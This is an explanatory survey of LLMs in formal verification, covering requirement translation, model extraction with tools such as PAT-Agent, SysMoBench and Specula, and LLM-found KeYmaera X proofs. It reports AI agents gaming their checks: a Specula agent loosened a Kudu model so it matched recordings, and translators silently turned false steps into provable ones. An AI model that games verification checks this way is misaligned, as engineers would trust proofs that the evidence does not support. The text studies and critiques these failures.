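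*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) presents REACT, a design from NASA's Ames Research Center in which users clarify requirements by judging example behaviours rather than descriptions. Because a requirement can be ambiguous, an LLM first lists its possible readings in restricted English. The tool then finds where the readings differ and shows the user a trace, a concrete sequence of events that one reading allows and another forbids. The user accepts or rejects the trace, and the tool discards the readings that disagree with that decision. FRET converts the surviving reading into temporal logic, and further modules look for conflicts between requirements and generate test cases.

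Mavridou and colleagues use the example of a NASA rover that, once on a path, "shall continue to move" and reach a traffic cone. A useful trace would show the rover stopping for a minute and then driving on to the cone. An engineer would accept this trace if the rover only has to arrive eventually, but reject it if the rover must move without stopping. The engineer can make this judgment without knowing any logic, and a few well-chosen traces may distinguish many interpretations. But the engineer can only choose among interpretations that REACT's LLM has listed. Mavridou and colleagues present REACT as a research idea and report no accuracy figures.

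### Comparing LLMs with specialists

Specifications that specialists wrote by hand provide another standard of comparison. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) used nine small aerospace systems that Lockheed Martin had developed as verification challenges. They include a monitor for redundant sensors, the switching logic of an autopilot and an algorithm that guides a drone towards a target. An earlier team had formalised 54 of the systems' 58 requirements with FRET and a companion tool, CoCoSim.

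SpecVerify, a method by Wang and colleagues, gives an LLM a requirement and the system's C code. The LLM writes a semi-formal version of the requirement that people can read, then turns it into assertions, which are conditions in the code that must hold whenever execution reaches them. The model checker ESBMC searches executions, up to a limited number of steps, for one that breaks an assertion. Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as the LLM.

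Wang and colleagues judged 46 of the 58 specifications (79.3%) logically equivalent to the handmade ones. Four had no handmade counterpart because the earlier team could not express those requirements in temporal logic. Agreement among the other 54 was 85%. In two cases Claude had simply swapped the assertions for two requirements. The researchers compared the specifications by hand, which they warn introduces subjective judgement.

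The paper's most prominent figure, 46.5%, is the share of the 58 properties for which the whole procedure completed the verification. CoCoSim achieved the same share. Most of the unfinished cases failed because the model checker ran out of time, so a better translation would not have helped them.

Specialists also make mistakes. In one control system, the earlier team had accidentally connected part of a check to a constant zero, so the check ignored inputs above 50. SpecVerify avoided this error because its LLM was given the code and matched the requirement to the variables itself. For example, it matched the condition "no failure" to an element of the array rtDW.Delay1_DSTATE, a name that an engineer would otherwise have to find.

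Showing the LLM the code also carries a risk. A specification should describe what the software should do, independently of the code. If the LLM derives it partly from the code, it may describe what the software already does, including its bugs, and the proof will then succeed despite them. SpecVerify found real errors in these systems, so its specifications did not merely copy the code's behavior. Comparing it with an LLM given only the requirement and a list of variables would show how large the risk is. The programs were also short, between 41 and 251 lines.

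### Formulas that are true for the wrong reason

Language models produce valid formulas more often than correct ones. When GPT-4o translated the spacecraft requirements in one attempt, 89.3% of its formulas were valid LTL, but only 43.8% were correct. Andresel and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 70 requirements and found that 95.7% of its formulas were valid and 68.5% were correct. Software can enforce validity by limiting the model to symbols that the grammar permits at each point, but it has no comparable way to ensure that a formula matches the requirement's meaning.

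A wrong formula is worse when almost any system satisfies it. For example, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so if P can never be true, the formula is vacuously true whatever Q is.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi et al., 2026) studies AI systems that translate steps of mathematical reasoning into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One step starts from 3ˣ = 5 and correctly arrives at the value 45. The researchers changed 45 to 51, which makes the step false, and gave it to a translation model called Kimina. Kimina had correctly declared x to be a real number in the original step (x is about 1.465), but in the altered step it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and an assumption that can never hold implies any conclusion, including the false one. Lean accepts the proof because the translated theorem is true, even though it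 is not the claim that the researchers entered.

The same thing can happen to a braking rule:

G ( obstacle_reported → F[0 s, 0.5 s] deceleration > 3 m/s² )

The requirement "when the car detects an obstacle, it shall brake within half a second" can be translated into a formula that a car satisfies if it never reports an obstacle. The proof would remain valid even if that car drove into a wall. This weakness is easy to overlook because the formula looks faithful to the requirement. The engineer could write the formula in terms of the actual distance to the obstacle instead, but the controller can measure that distance only through its sensors, so the proof would then need an assumption about how well they work.

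If a project's assumptions contradict each other, every safety theorem that relies on them is vacuously true. For example, no car has a braking rate b that satisfies both b > 5 and b < 4, so a proof that assumes both doesn't show that any real car is safe. Such contradictions can easily arise when several people or AI agents add assumptions to a shared file.

Cornish and colleagues call Kimina's behaviour silent correction, which means translating a false statement into a true one. To measure it, they tested eight translation systems on 12,784 reasoning steps and altered versions of them from four mathematical datasets. If a theorem prover can prove the translation of a false step, that reveals an error without anyone having to read the formula. All four models specially trained to translate into Lean showed high rates of silent correction, and those that translated correct steps best were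 also the most likely to "repair" false ones. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it much less.

These results concern mathematics, and the rates may not carry over to requirements for machines, but the danger is the same. Suppose an engineer types "4 metres" where the design needs 40. If the translator corrects the mistake without reporting it, the specification may be right, but the engineer won't learn that the requirements document is wrong, and the people who build and test the brakes will work from that document.

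Although any error the test exposes is almost certainly real, the test also misses every wrong formula that happens to have the right truth value. Cornish and colleagues point out that a system could get a perfect score by translating every true step into "0 = 0" and every false one into "0 = 1".

### What the checks can catch

Translating a formula back into plain language can catch errors that a reader would notice in the description, such as "at some point" in place of "throughout", if the description is accurate and the reader is attentive. When Ye and Yin had LLMs compare the requirement with the formula directly, two models agreed with experts in 92.8% and 94.4% of cases, but one of them handled only 14 of 42 examples with nested time windows correctly. The panel that compared the requirement with a description reached 99.5% agreement and got all 81 nested examples right, but it was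 tested on a separate set, so the results are only roughly comparable. In one of its two errors, the panel accepted a formula that grouped an "and" and an "or" wrongly, and ordinary English often leaves such grouping unclear too.

A vacuity test finds rules that are never triggered. For the braking rule, the engineer uses a model checker to search for a run in which the modelled car reports an obstacle. If there is no such run, the rule holds only because the car never reports an obstacle. The test catches this case but misses a car that reports only one obstacle in a thousand, because a single report is enough to pass.

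Consistency tests look for conflicts between requirements. In LTLGUARD, a solver searches for a sequence of events that satisfies all the formulas together. If none exists, the solver returns a smaller group of conflicting formulas, which shows the engineer where to look. For requirements or assumptions that involve arithmetic, an SMT solver determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. For example, it would find the contradiction between b > 5 and b < 4.

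The basic form of this test misses some conflicts. Suppose one requirement calls for a deceleration above 3 m/s² whenever the gap is below 40 metres, and another limits deceleration to 2 m/s² on wet roads. The car can satisfy both on a dry road, so the solver reports that they are consistent. To find the conflict, the engineer has to add the conditions that the road is wet and the gap is below 40 metres. An LLM could suggest such combinations for the solver to check. A set of formulas can pass every such test and still have all its thresholds wrong.

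In a mutation test, an engineer deliberately damages the controller or its model and checks that the specification now fails. If a car with its brakes disconnected still passes, the specification is too weak. The half-second rule catches disconnected brakes, provided that the car reports obstacles. But a controller that only taps the brakes repeatedly can still pass, and testing this mutant shows that the rule needs a minimum braking time. Wang and colleagues mention earlier research that applied the idea to ordinary software, in which LLM-written conditions detected 64 historical bugs. They also note that the method relied on existing test cases, and so could find only familiar kinds of failure.

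Concrete traces let an engineer test a formula without reading it. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* considers only logics in which a program can evaluate a formula on any given inputs and outputs. With such a formula, an engineer can mark each recorded test drive as acceptable or not and check whether the formula gives the same results. Traces are especially good for finding wrong thresholds and time limits, provided that they include values close to the limit. For example, if a formula has a threshold of 45 metres instead of 40, the error can show up only in drives where the gap falls between the two.

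None of these tests replaces careful comparison by people who understand both the requirement and the logic, but that comparison takes a lot of expert time. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) reports that four experts needed about eight person-months to build FaithAlign, a benchmark in which annotators mark exactly where a Lean translation departs from its mathematical source. The automatic tests are most useful for deciding which formulas people should check this carefully.

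### Requirements that nobody wrote down

All these checks start from something already written. If a requirement is mistranslated, someone can compare the sentence with the formula and find the difference. A gap within a sentence is also fairly easy to find. If the engineer writes "brake soon", the STL formula needs a time limit that the sentence does not give, and a tool such as Ye and Yin's can prompt the engineer for it.

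These checks can miss a requirement that nobody wrote. Suppose the braking car's specification has no rule about traffic behind it. Translating the formulas back into English will describe each one accurately but won't show that the rule is missing. The consistency test becomes easier to pass, since there is one formula fewer to conflict with the rest. An engineer could create a mutant that brakes at full force for a drifting plastic bag, but would have to think of the danger first. Traces offer the best chance of finding the omission, because someone who watches the car brake sharply in dense traffic may realise that a rule is missing. That depends on which traces the tool shows and who is watching.

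Mavridou and colleagues cite the report on the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example of errors in requirements that were discovered only in operation. Investigators concluded that the lander's engines probably shut down too early during its descent in December 1999, because the software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for contact with the ground. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such a signal, but the software requirements did not describe it, so even a correct translation of those requirements into a formal specification would not have fixed the problem.

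Wang and colleagues also found smaller cases where the document left out information. The team that had specified Lockheed Martin's airspeed monitor by hand had assumed that the aircraft's weight is greater than zero, but the document did not mention this, and Claude left it out. For the redundant-sensor monitor, the document describes an error simply as a difference between the input signals, and Claude followed that description. The real system compares three signals, accepts the majority and marks the odd one out as faulty. In a conventional project, verification engineers would have settled such points by talking to the people who know the aircraft. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fully automatic procedure does not allow this.

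Their evidence is too limited to support their conclusion that LLMs cannot improve or extend a requirement. They tested a few cases with one model from 2024, and they asked it to translate the requirements, not to criticise them. A current model might well propose "weight greater than zero", or ask about traffic behind the car, if asked what the document leaves out. Ammann's plan for ARIA depends on this kind of help.

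Measuring how well models find missing requirements is hard, because a fair score would need a complete list of requirements for comparison. Researchers could remove requirements from a mature specification and see which ones a model restores. However, this would only test whether the model can find omissions that people have already noticed, perhaps after an accident, and the model might do well simply because the accident report was in its training data.

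## Building the formal model with AI

Once engineers have a specification, they need a formal model to check it against. An 18-line listing was enough for the braking car, but for a real product, an engineer or an AI has to extract the model from existing material such as design documents, architecture diagrams, source code or a simulation model.

The form of the model depends on the tool that will check it. A transition system lists the states a machine can be in and the steps between them. A timed automaton adds clocks and limits when the machine may take a step and how long it may wait. In such a model, the car's controller would reset a clock at every decision and have to decide again before the clock passes 0.1 seconds. An architecture model can give each component a contract that states what the component requires and what it guarantees in return.

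If the machine hasn't been built yet, the model is a design, and engineers can change it until it meets the specification and then build the machine to match. If the machine already exists, a change that makes the model meet the specification may mean that the model no longer matches the machine.

### A generate, check and repair loop

*PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns an English description into a transition system for the PAT model checker. Its running example is a car with a driver, a key, a door and an engine. The user also lists properties and the answer expected for each. For instance, the model should have no reachable state in which the car is driving while its owner is outside.

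OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, reads the description and fills in tables of constants, variables and actions. For the action "start driving", it may infer conditions that the description leaves out, such as having fuel in the tank. It then writes a line-by-line plan in English. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, translates the plan into PAT's language using a syntax guide and a similar worked example. PAT then checks every property and compares the results with the expected ones.

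In the example, PAT found a run in which the owner unlocks the car, gets in, starts the engine and gets out, and the car then drives off. PAT-Agent looks for the action most likely to have caused the problem, favouring those that occur late or often in the run. Here it picks "start driving" and prompts Claude to tighten that action's conditions, for example by requiring the owner to be inside. PAT then checks the new model, and the loop continues for up to five rounds.

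Zuo and colleagues tested the method on 40 systems with 133 properties. When a single LLM wrote the model directly, between 37.5% and 52.5% of the models gave every expected answer, depending on the LLM. With the planning step, 75% did so before any repair, 87.5% after two rounds of repair and 100% after five. The direct attempts had no repair loop, so 75% is the fairer comparison. The final 100% is also partly due to the test's design, because the loop edits a model until PAT gives the expected answers, and the score counts those same answers.

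A user study gives better evidence that the tool helps people. Ten participants used PAT-Agent, and ten others could use any other resource, including LLMs. The PAT-Agent group's models produced correct results for 96.9% of the reference properties, compared with 66.3% for the other group. The PAT-Agent group took 12.9 minutes on average, and the other group took 17.1. The four tasks were modest, and one was the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle.

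The repair is a useful design change if the car is still being designed, because it shows engineers that the car must detect whether someone is in the driver's seat. But if the car is already in production without such a sensor, the repaired model does not describe it accurately. PAT-Agent's score is the same in both cases because it compares the model with the user's expectations, not with the actual car.

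### Modelling in dialogue with an engineer

*UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) keeps an engineer involved throughout. It connects Claude to Uppaal, a long-established model checker for timed automata, so that Claude can edit a model, run queries and read counterexamples. Claude proposes and explains, but a claim about the model counts as a result only if Uppaal's analysis supports it.

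One of their seven case studies is a conveyor belt that carries red and black boxes past a piston, which must push off the black ones. When a black box passes a sensor, the controller resets a clock, and the piston fires when the clock reaches 75. Boxes can follow each other at intervals of 10, so a second black box can reset the clock before the first one reaches the piston, and the first then passes without being pushed off. Claude identified this fault, confirmed it with Uppaal and gave each black box its own timer. It also checked that the property failed again with too few timers, as in the mutation test from the previous section. The whole session took 17 minutes.

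Uppaal also exposed mistakes by Claude. In a model of a network that sends messages on a fixed schedule, Claude predicted that a certain clock error would make a message late in one case out of 64. Uppaal's simulations estimated the probability at about 3%, and an exhaustive search then found a second failing case, making it two in 64. In another session, Claude predicted that removing a time limit from a protocol would let two processes use the same resource at once. Uppaal showed that they still could not, although other properties failed.

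A model checker can detect these mistakes because they concern how a given model behaves, but it cannot determine whether the model correctly represents the real system. In another case study, Claude built a model of a storm-water pond from scratch, with random rain, differential equations for the water level and an outlet that a controller adjusts every half-hour. Uppaal then learned a controller that was meant to keep the level between 1 and 2.5 metres without overflowing. The controller kept the pond close to its minimum because the heaviest rain brought in 180 cubic metres a minute and the open outlet could release only 60. Doubling the outlet in the model raised the average level from 1.08 to 1.32 metres. That change is useful for designing a new pond, but if the pond already exists, the model would no longer match its actual outlet.

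Dolog and colleagues were impressed that Claude fixed two bugs in a lane-changing model after their own repeated attempts had failed. But each case study was a single session, and they describe their conclusions as judgements rather than measurements.

### How much of the evidence is small

Small studies dominate the wider literature too. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 peer-reviewed articles selected from 1,193 search results. It counts 16 with strong or promising results, including PAT-Agent, and five with weak ones. Most of the proposed methods were tried on small, hand-picked examples, and very few on large or industrially representative systems. Several studies mainly checked whether a formal model compiled, not whether it described the system. The newest LLMs in the review were GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which appeared in one article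 each.

Only two of the 34 articles focus on deriving models from existing code. This is a serious gap for cyber-physical systems, where the control software often exists long before anyone tries to verify it. Researchers can also best measure whether a model is right when they derive it from existing code, because they can run the code and compare its behavior with the model's.

### SysMoBench and the gap between syntax and conformance

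*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for eleven systems, each with 175 to 5,360 lines of source code. Four come from the Asterinas operating system, including a spinlock, which lets only one thread at a time use a resource. The others coordinate several computers and include parts of Etcd, Redis and ZooKeeper, which are widely used to store and share data. None of the eleven controls a plant, so the benchmark is relevant only to the software half of a cyber-physical system's model.

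The LLM has to write its model in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its variables and the actions that change them. SysMoBench scores each model on four measures:

- Syntax: whether the model follows the grammar of TLA+.
- Runtime: the share of the model's actions that a model checker can execute without errors.
- Conformance: the share of the code's logged actions that the model reproduces. The benchmark runs the real system, records what it does, and checks whether the model can follow the same path.
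- Invariants: the share of the system's required properties that hold in the model.

The 2025 results for Claude Sonnet 4, the best model tested, show how quickly the scores fall as systems grow:

| System and method | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock, written directly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Etcd, written directly | 100% | 25.0% | 7.7% | 69.2% |
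| Etcd, translated statement by statement | 100% | 66.7% | 15.4% | 92.3% |

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did not get past the syntax stage when they wrote the formal model of Etcd directly. The invariant scores are higher than the conformance scores, but they can overstate a formal model's quality because a model that can do very little also breaks very few safety rules. Across the benchmark, the generated models violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens.

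In May 2026, *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, a SIGOPS article by the benchmark's developers, described a rerun with eleven newer LLMs. Most scored close to 100% on syntax. Average scores were around 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants, but Gemini 3.1 reached 81% on invariants. The rerun measured conformance differently, by testing each step of a recording separately, so its figures do not show how much LLMs had improved since 2025.

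The developers trace many of the errors to textbooks. Some months earlier, they had asked Claude to model Etcd's version of Raft, a protocol that lets several computers agree on a shared log. The result passed the syntax check and ran, but it was essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had very little to do with how Etcd divides the work into steps. An engineer who verified it would have rechecked the published protocol and learned almost nothing about Etcd.

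A ZooKeeper model written by Claude Sonnet contains a subtler error. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each server keeps a map with one entry per voter, so a new vote replaces that voter's old one. Claude instead added every vote to a set, a common pattern in formal-methods textbooks. When a server changed its vote, the model kept both votes, so a later count could include one that the real system had discarded.

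The same model also left out something that ZooKeeper does. When a message arrives from a later election round, the real server advances its own round counter and then processes the message. Claude merged these steps into a single condition, which blocked the message. For a safety proof, omissions like this are more dangerous than extra behaviour. Extra behaviour tends to cause false alarms, which someone will investigate, but the model checker never examines behaviour that is missing from the model, so the proof succeeds anyway.

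### Agents that run the code

In the 2025 experiment, LLMs received error messages when a model failed to compile or run, but no feedback on conformance. An agent that can run the system and compare its model with the results does much better. SIGOPS reports that one such agent, Specula, gets full marks for conformance and invariants on SysMoBench's current tasks. The same team built the agent and the benchmark.

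*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that read a program, its documentation and its bug reports, then write a TLA+ model with invariants. The agents add logging to the program, run it and check whether the model can reproduce the logged behavior. If it can't, they repair the model.

This invites a form of reward hacking, because the easiest repair is to let the model do almost anything. An agent modelling how a server in the Kudu database updates its log made its model fit the recordings by letting the server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. In the model, a delayed message could delete entries that the servers had already agreed on. Specula caught the error by also model-checking the repaired model against the protocol's invariants. A model that let the braking car accelerate at any time would likewise match every recorded drive but fail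 when checked against v² ≤ 2bD.

The invariants can be wrong as well. The Raft protocol requires servers to save an entry to disk before treating it as final, but MongoDB's developers deliberately allow a faster setting that only requires the entry to be in memory. Specula found this in the project's revision history and wrote a weaker invariant. The textbook invariant would have led it to report this design choice as a bug.

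Using Claude Opus 4.8 in its default configuration, Cheng and colleagues applied Specula to 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They have reported 89 to the developers, who have confirmed 68. Each run took 1.4 to 9.9 hours, whereas the team's earlier handwritten models took months. This is strong evidence that AI can now write useful models of real software, and it is a better guide than the 46% figure to what the best tools can do.

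A model's agreement with recordings of the program is weaker evidence when the goal is a proof than when it is finding bugs. Specula tries to reproduce each suspected bug in the real program, which usually exposes mistakes in the model. When the model checker finds nothing, there is no bug to reproduce, so this check can't expose them. The recordings cover only what the program did while the agents were recording, and in one SysMoBench run they never included one of a lock's operations. An engineer who wants to rely on a clean result needs another reason to believe that the model leaves nothing out.

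### Translation by fixed rules

When the source language has a precisely defined meaning, a conventional program can translate code into a model by fixed rules, one for each construct in the language. For example, an "if" becomes two actions with opposite conditions, and an assignment becomes an action that changes one variable. If each rule preserves the meaning of its construct, and the rules fit together correctly, the model leaves out nothing that the code does.

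Translation errors are easier to correct when a fixed rule produces the models. Suppose an LLM translates a hundred controllers and mishandles a timer in three of them. Someone has to find each error separately, and correcting them doesn't prevent the same mistake in the next controller. If a fixed rule mishandles timers, every model with a timer is wrong, but a single failed comparison with the code can expose the fault. The developers can then correct the rule and regenerate all the models. They can also prove the rule correct once, whereas an LLM's output needs checking each time. However, the translator is part of the trusted base. Until someone notices a fault in a rule, all the models it affects share that fault, so comparing them with each other won't reveal it.

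*Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao et al., 2026) combines fixed rules with an LLM. The rules rewrite Python code as a loop with a counter that records which block runs next, which is much closer to the form of a TLA+ model. An LLM then writes the model from the rewritten code. Across eight openly available LLMs, this raised the average overlap between the states of the generated model and those of a reference model from 33.9% to 54.2%. However, the share of generated models that ran at the first attempt fell slightly, from 26.8% to 24.6%, and only models that ran could receive an overlap score. The programs were short exercises, and the LLMs were well behind the best of 2026. Conformance in SysMoBench's Etcd results also improved when the LLM translated statement by statement along the code's control flow, but it only doubled to 15.4%.

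Fixed rules need a source with a defined meaning, which an English design document does not have. They also copy detail that no requirement depends on, so the resulting model may have too many states to check. Deciding what to leave out takes judgement, and LLMs can help with this. When Specula modelled a hash table shared by several threads, it left out the hash function but kept the one-byte marker on each slot, because the marker could affect whether entries get lost.

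Some projects therefore combine the methods. Newcomb and Ochoa describe tools in which an LLM only identifies the model's elements, such as processes and the relations between them, and an ordinary algorithm assembles them. Req2LTL divides the work the same way for formulas. An engineer can check a list of elements much more easily than a finished model. Errors in assembly again come from the algorithm's rules.

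### Architecture models with contracts

A single model of a large machine may be too big for any checker. Collins Aerospace (2025) uses architecture models in a standard language called AADL and attaches a contract to each component. The contract lists assumptions about the component's inputs and guarantees about its behaviour when those assumptions hold. In the braking car, the radar might guarantee a distance correct to within one metre. If the controller assumes an error of at most half a metre, a tool called AGREE can report the mismatch from their contracts alone. AGREE also checks whether the components' guarantees together imply the guarantee of the whole system.

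Writing contracts and interpreting AGREE's counterexamples takes training in formal methods. Collins Aerospace (2025) developed an AI assistant called AGREE-Dog to help with both tasks. LLM-written artifacts also come without a documented rationale or links to the requirements they are supposed to implement, so a reviewer cannot easily tell why a component has a particular contract or which requirements remain uncovered. The company's later work deals with this problem as well.

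Tahat, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, tested an approach that guides the LLM with explicit rules. The test case was Isolette, a standard example based on an infant incubator's temperature control. The guided LLM produced a result in 25 minutes, using about 4 million tokens (the units of text that LLMs process). The unguided baselines used nearly 19 million input tokens and had not produced verifiable code after 33 minutes.

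Tahat also reports a roughly 58-fold increase in "task throughput". Throughput normally means tasks completed per unit of time, so the figure measures speed, not correctness. The two running times differ by only a third, so nearly all of the increase must come from the number of tasks each run completed. The ratio therefore depends heavily on what counts as a task and on baselines that never finished the job.

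In a separate measurement of correctness, the guided approach formally verified 100% of the predefined Scala application code. This is a better result than high throughput, though it comes from one well-known example. It shows that the code meets its formal specification, but not that the specification accurately reflects the requirements document, which is more than 40 pages long.

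## Finding proofs for systems that mix software and physics

A model checker can explore SysMoBench's systems because they change in steps. A model with differential equations usually needs a theorem prover instead, which requires finding a proof. KeYmaera X, the prover for hybrid systems, finds some proofs automatically. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on 141 problems about nonlinear differential equations, with a minute for each. KeYmaera X proved 85 automatically, up from 59 the year before, and 101 with scripts that people wrote for specific problems. Of eight larger case studies involving trains, aircraft and robots, it proved five automatically and all eight with scripts.

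Writing a script takes an expert, sometimes for days. Kabra and colleagues tested whether an LLM could do it instead.

### Why these proofs resist automation

The braking car's differential equations are easy to solve. After t seconds of braking, the speed is v − bt and the distance covered is a quadratic in t. A prover can substitute these formulas, leaving a problem in polynomial arithmetic that an algorithm can decide. Most nonlinear differential equations have no such solution. For those, the prover needs an invariant, a condition that stays true as the system evolves and that the prover can check from the rates of change without solving the equations.

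A chemical reactor from Kabra and colleagues' experiments shows how much a good invariant can do. Two substances, A and B, react and give off heat, and the reaction speeds up as the reactor gets hotter. The equations are

A′ = −k_A·r and Temp′ = k_T·r

where r, the speed of the reaction, depends on A, B and the temperature. The quantity k_A·Temp + k_T·A never changes, because the two contributions of r cancel. A cannot fall below zero, so the temperature can rise by at most (k_T/k_A)·A. If each mole of A that reacts heats the reactor by 2 degrees and 30 moles remain, the temperature can rise by no more than 60 degrees. This is true however fast the reaction runs and whenever the controller switches it on or off. Once someone has thought of the invariant, checking it takes one line of algebra.

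Most numerical methods, such as reachability analysis, don't work when a proof must cover a system that runs indefinitely and has symbolic parameters. A train operator, for example, wants a theorem that holds for any train weight and for as long as the train runs.

Loops need invariants too, and a slightly wrong one is useless. Kabra and colleagues give a small example in their instructions to the LLM. A program starts with x = 1, fails if x is below 1 at the beginning of any round, and lets x grow during each round. The specification is x ≥ 0. The invariant cannot be x = 1, which stops holding as soon as x grows, or x ≥ 0, which allows x = 0.5, where the program fails. The condition x ≥ 1 works. With a dozen variables and several operating modes, finding a condition that is neither too strong nor too weak can take most of the effort.

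LLMs also have little to learn from, since few KeYmaera X proofs are available online. Mathematics and ordinary software offer far more examples.

### The logic and its game version

The one-line theorem about the braking car is a formula of Platzer's differential dynamic logic. KeYmaera X proves such a formula backwards, replacing each goal with simpler ones. For a loop, the user supplies an invariant, and the prover creates separate goals to show that the invariant holds at the start, still holds after one pass through the loop, and implies the safety requirement. When only arithmetic remains, KeYmaera X passes it to an outside solver such as Z3.

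A list of these steps is called a tactic. The kernel that checks the steps has only about 1,700 lines of code, but it accepts arithmetic facts from the solver without checking them (Mitsch, 2021, *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X*). Developers are working on a verified replacement for the solver.

In the braking theorem, the square brackets cover every choice the model allows, whoever makes it. Engineers often need to distinguish the controller's choices from those of the surroundings. Platzer did this in *Differential Game Logic* (2014) by dividing the choices between two players, Angel and Demon. Angel usually stands for the controller and Demon for everything the controller cannot influence. The formula ⟨game⟩ P means that Angel has a strategy that makes P true whatever Demon does. Proving this requires finding a strategy as well as an invariant.

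### Propose, check and summarise

Kabra and colleagues built a loop around KeYmaera X using GPT-5, an OpenAI LLM from August 2025. GPT-5 first analyses the theorem by listing what each player controls, identifying operating modes in which the system behaves differently (such as growth, decay or equilibrium), and describing the overall course of the game.

The loop then repeats three steps. GPT-5 proposes a tactic, using a guide to the tactic language and a summary of earlier attempts. KeYmaera X runs it. If the proof is incomplete, GPT-5 reads the output and writes a new summary of what it has established, what went wrong and what to try next. The guide recommends adding only one or two steps at a time and printing the remaining goals, so that even a failed attempt gives GPT-5 useful information.

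With the summaries, GPT-5 proved all five theorems. An agent that instead received the full list of its earlier tactics and their results proved two, and KeYmaera X's own automation proved none. Kabra and colleagues added the summaries to condense long records that contained little useful information.

Besides the reactor, the case studies were:

- **Coolant:** a nuclear plant's cooling system must absorb a required amount of heat by a deadline without using too much coolant.
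- **Train:** a train must stop before the end of its authorised track. It has ordinary brakes and air brakes whose force builds up gradually.
- **Predators and prey:** a forest department must keep two animal populations above minimum levels.
- **Oscillators:** two coupled Van der Pol oscillators, a standard nonlinear test system, must start in such a way that the sum of their positions never exceeds a limit.

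Each theorem got eight runs, in two batches of four, with a limit of $12 per batch. A batch ended when one of its runs found a proof or the money ran out.

| Case study | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant | $6.9, 47 minutes | $5.8, 40 minutes |
| Train | $7.0, 44 minutes | $5.2, 31 minutes |
| Predators and prey | $12.0, 93 minutes, no proof | $3.6, 28 minutes |
| Chemical reactor | $2.0, 17 minutes | $3.7, 32 minutes |
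| Oscillators | $3.3, 27 minutes | $5.5, 41 minutes |

Nine of the ten batches produced a proof. The coolant proof had taken a human expert three days, although Kabra and colleagues describe this figure as anecdotal. Even if an expert needed only one day, spending $7 and less than an hour instead would be a very large saving.

Without summaries, the agent proved only the reactor and oscillator theorems. Its two reactor batches cost slightly less than those with summaries ($5.1 against $5.7), but its oscillator batches cost more ($15.2 against $8.8). Summaries therefore seem to matter most when a proof needs many attempts.

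### Predators and prey

In the forest example, x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. They change according to the Lotka–Volterra equations:

x′ = ax − bxy

y′ = dxy − gy

Prey breed at rate a, and predators die at rate g. The xy terms describe predators eating prey, which reduces the number of prey and lets the predators multiply. The forest department can release predators and prey but cannot remove either. The department does not know when it will next have money for a release, so Demon chooses how long the equations run and how many rounds there are.

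Suppose, with invented figures, that a = 0.6, b = 0.02, d = 0.001 and g = 0.3 per year. The forest has 220 prey and 18 predators, and the minimum levels are 150 and 15. If the department does nothing, the prey rise to about 580, the predators multiply in response, and after about ten years the prey fall below 150. An analysis of the first five years would show no problem. The 2025 ARCH-COMP competition included a benchmark with these dynamics, but tools had to analyze only 3.64 time units.

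The department can avoid the cycle altogether. Factoring the equations gives

x′ = x(a − by)

y′ = y(dx − g)

Both rates are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b. With the invented figures, this equilibrium is 300 prey and 30 predators. If the department releases 80 prey and 12 predators, the populations stay at those levels however long Demon lets the equations run, and the department releases nothing at the next opportunity.

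This strategy requires that neither population is already above its equilibrium level, since the department cannot remove animals. The loop invariant therefore needs upper limits as well as the required minimums:

x_min ≤ x ≤ g/d and y_min ≤ y ≤ a/b, with a, b, d and g all positive.

The lower limits are the specification. The upper limits guarantee that the amounts to release, g/d − x and a/b − y, are never negative. After each round the populations are at equilibrium, which satisfies all four limits if the equilibrium is above the minimums. The theorem assumes it is, and GPT-5 repeated the assumption in its invariant.

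GPT-5 also had to prove that populations at equilibrium stay there. The rule that experts use most often for differential equations does not directly apply, because proving that x stays at g/d would require x′ to be zero throughout the region where the equations run, and x changes when the populations are not at equilibrium. GPT-5 instead used a rarer rule, the differential radical invariant. Under this rule, a quantity that starts at zero stays at zero if its derivatives up to a certain order are all zero at the start. Z3 can check this condition by arithmetic.

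The finished tactic has 49 lines. A few steps introduce the fact 1 = 1 to work around a bug in KeYmaera X. The bug makes the prover reject a valid step, so it wastes effort but cannot make a false theorem appear true.

The strategy depends on exact numbers. If the department miscounts and releases 79 prey instead of 80, the populations circle the equilibrium at a small distance, and there may be slightly more than 300 prey at the next release. The invariant then no longer holds, so the proof does not apply. The forest would probably be fine, but to be sure, an engineer would have to prove a different theorem that allows for such errors. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) introduces a version of differential dynamic logic for robust systems, roughly those whose properties survive small disturbances.

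### From a proof to a controller

A proof that Angel can win may rely on a strategy nobody would want. In the train theorem, Angel wins by braking from the start and never releasing the brakes, because the theorem requires the train to be safe but doesn't require it to make progress.

Kabra and colleagues therefore also asked for control policies. The user describes the desired solution in ordinary language, such as "set the system to its equilibrium point as soon as possible" for the forest. The tool must produce a formal policy that never loses and always leaves the controller a permitted action. It must also find the starting conditions under which the policy succeeds, which people had supplied in the earlier experiments.

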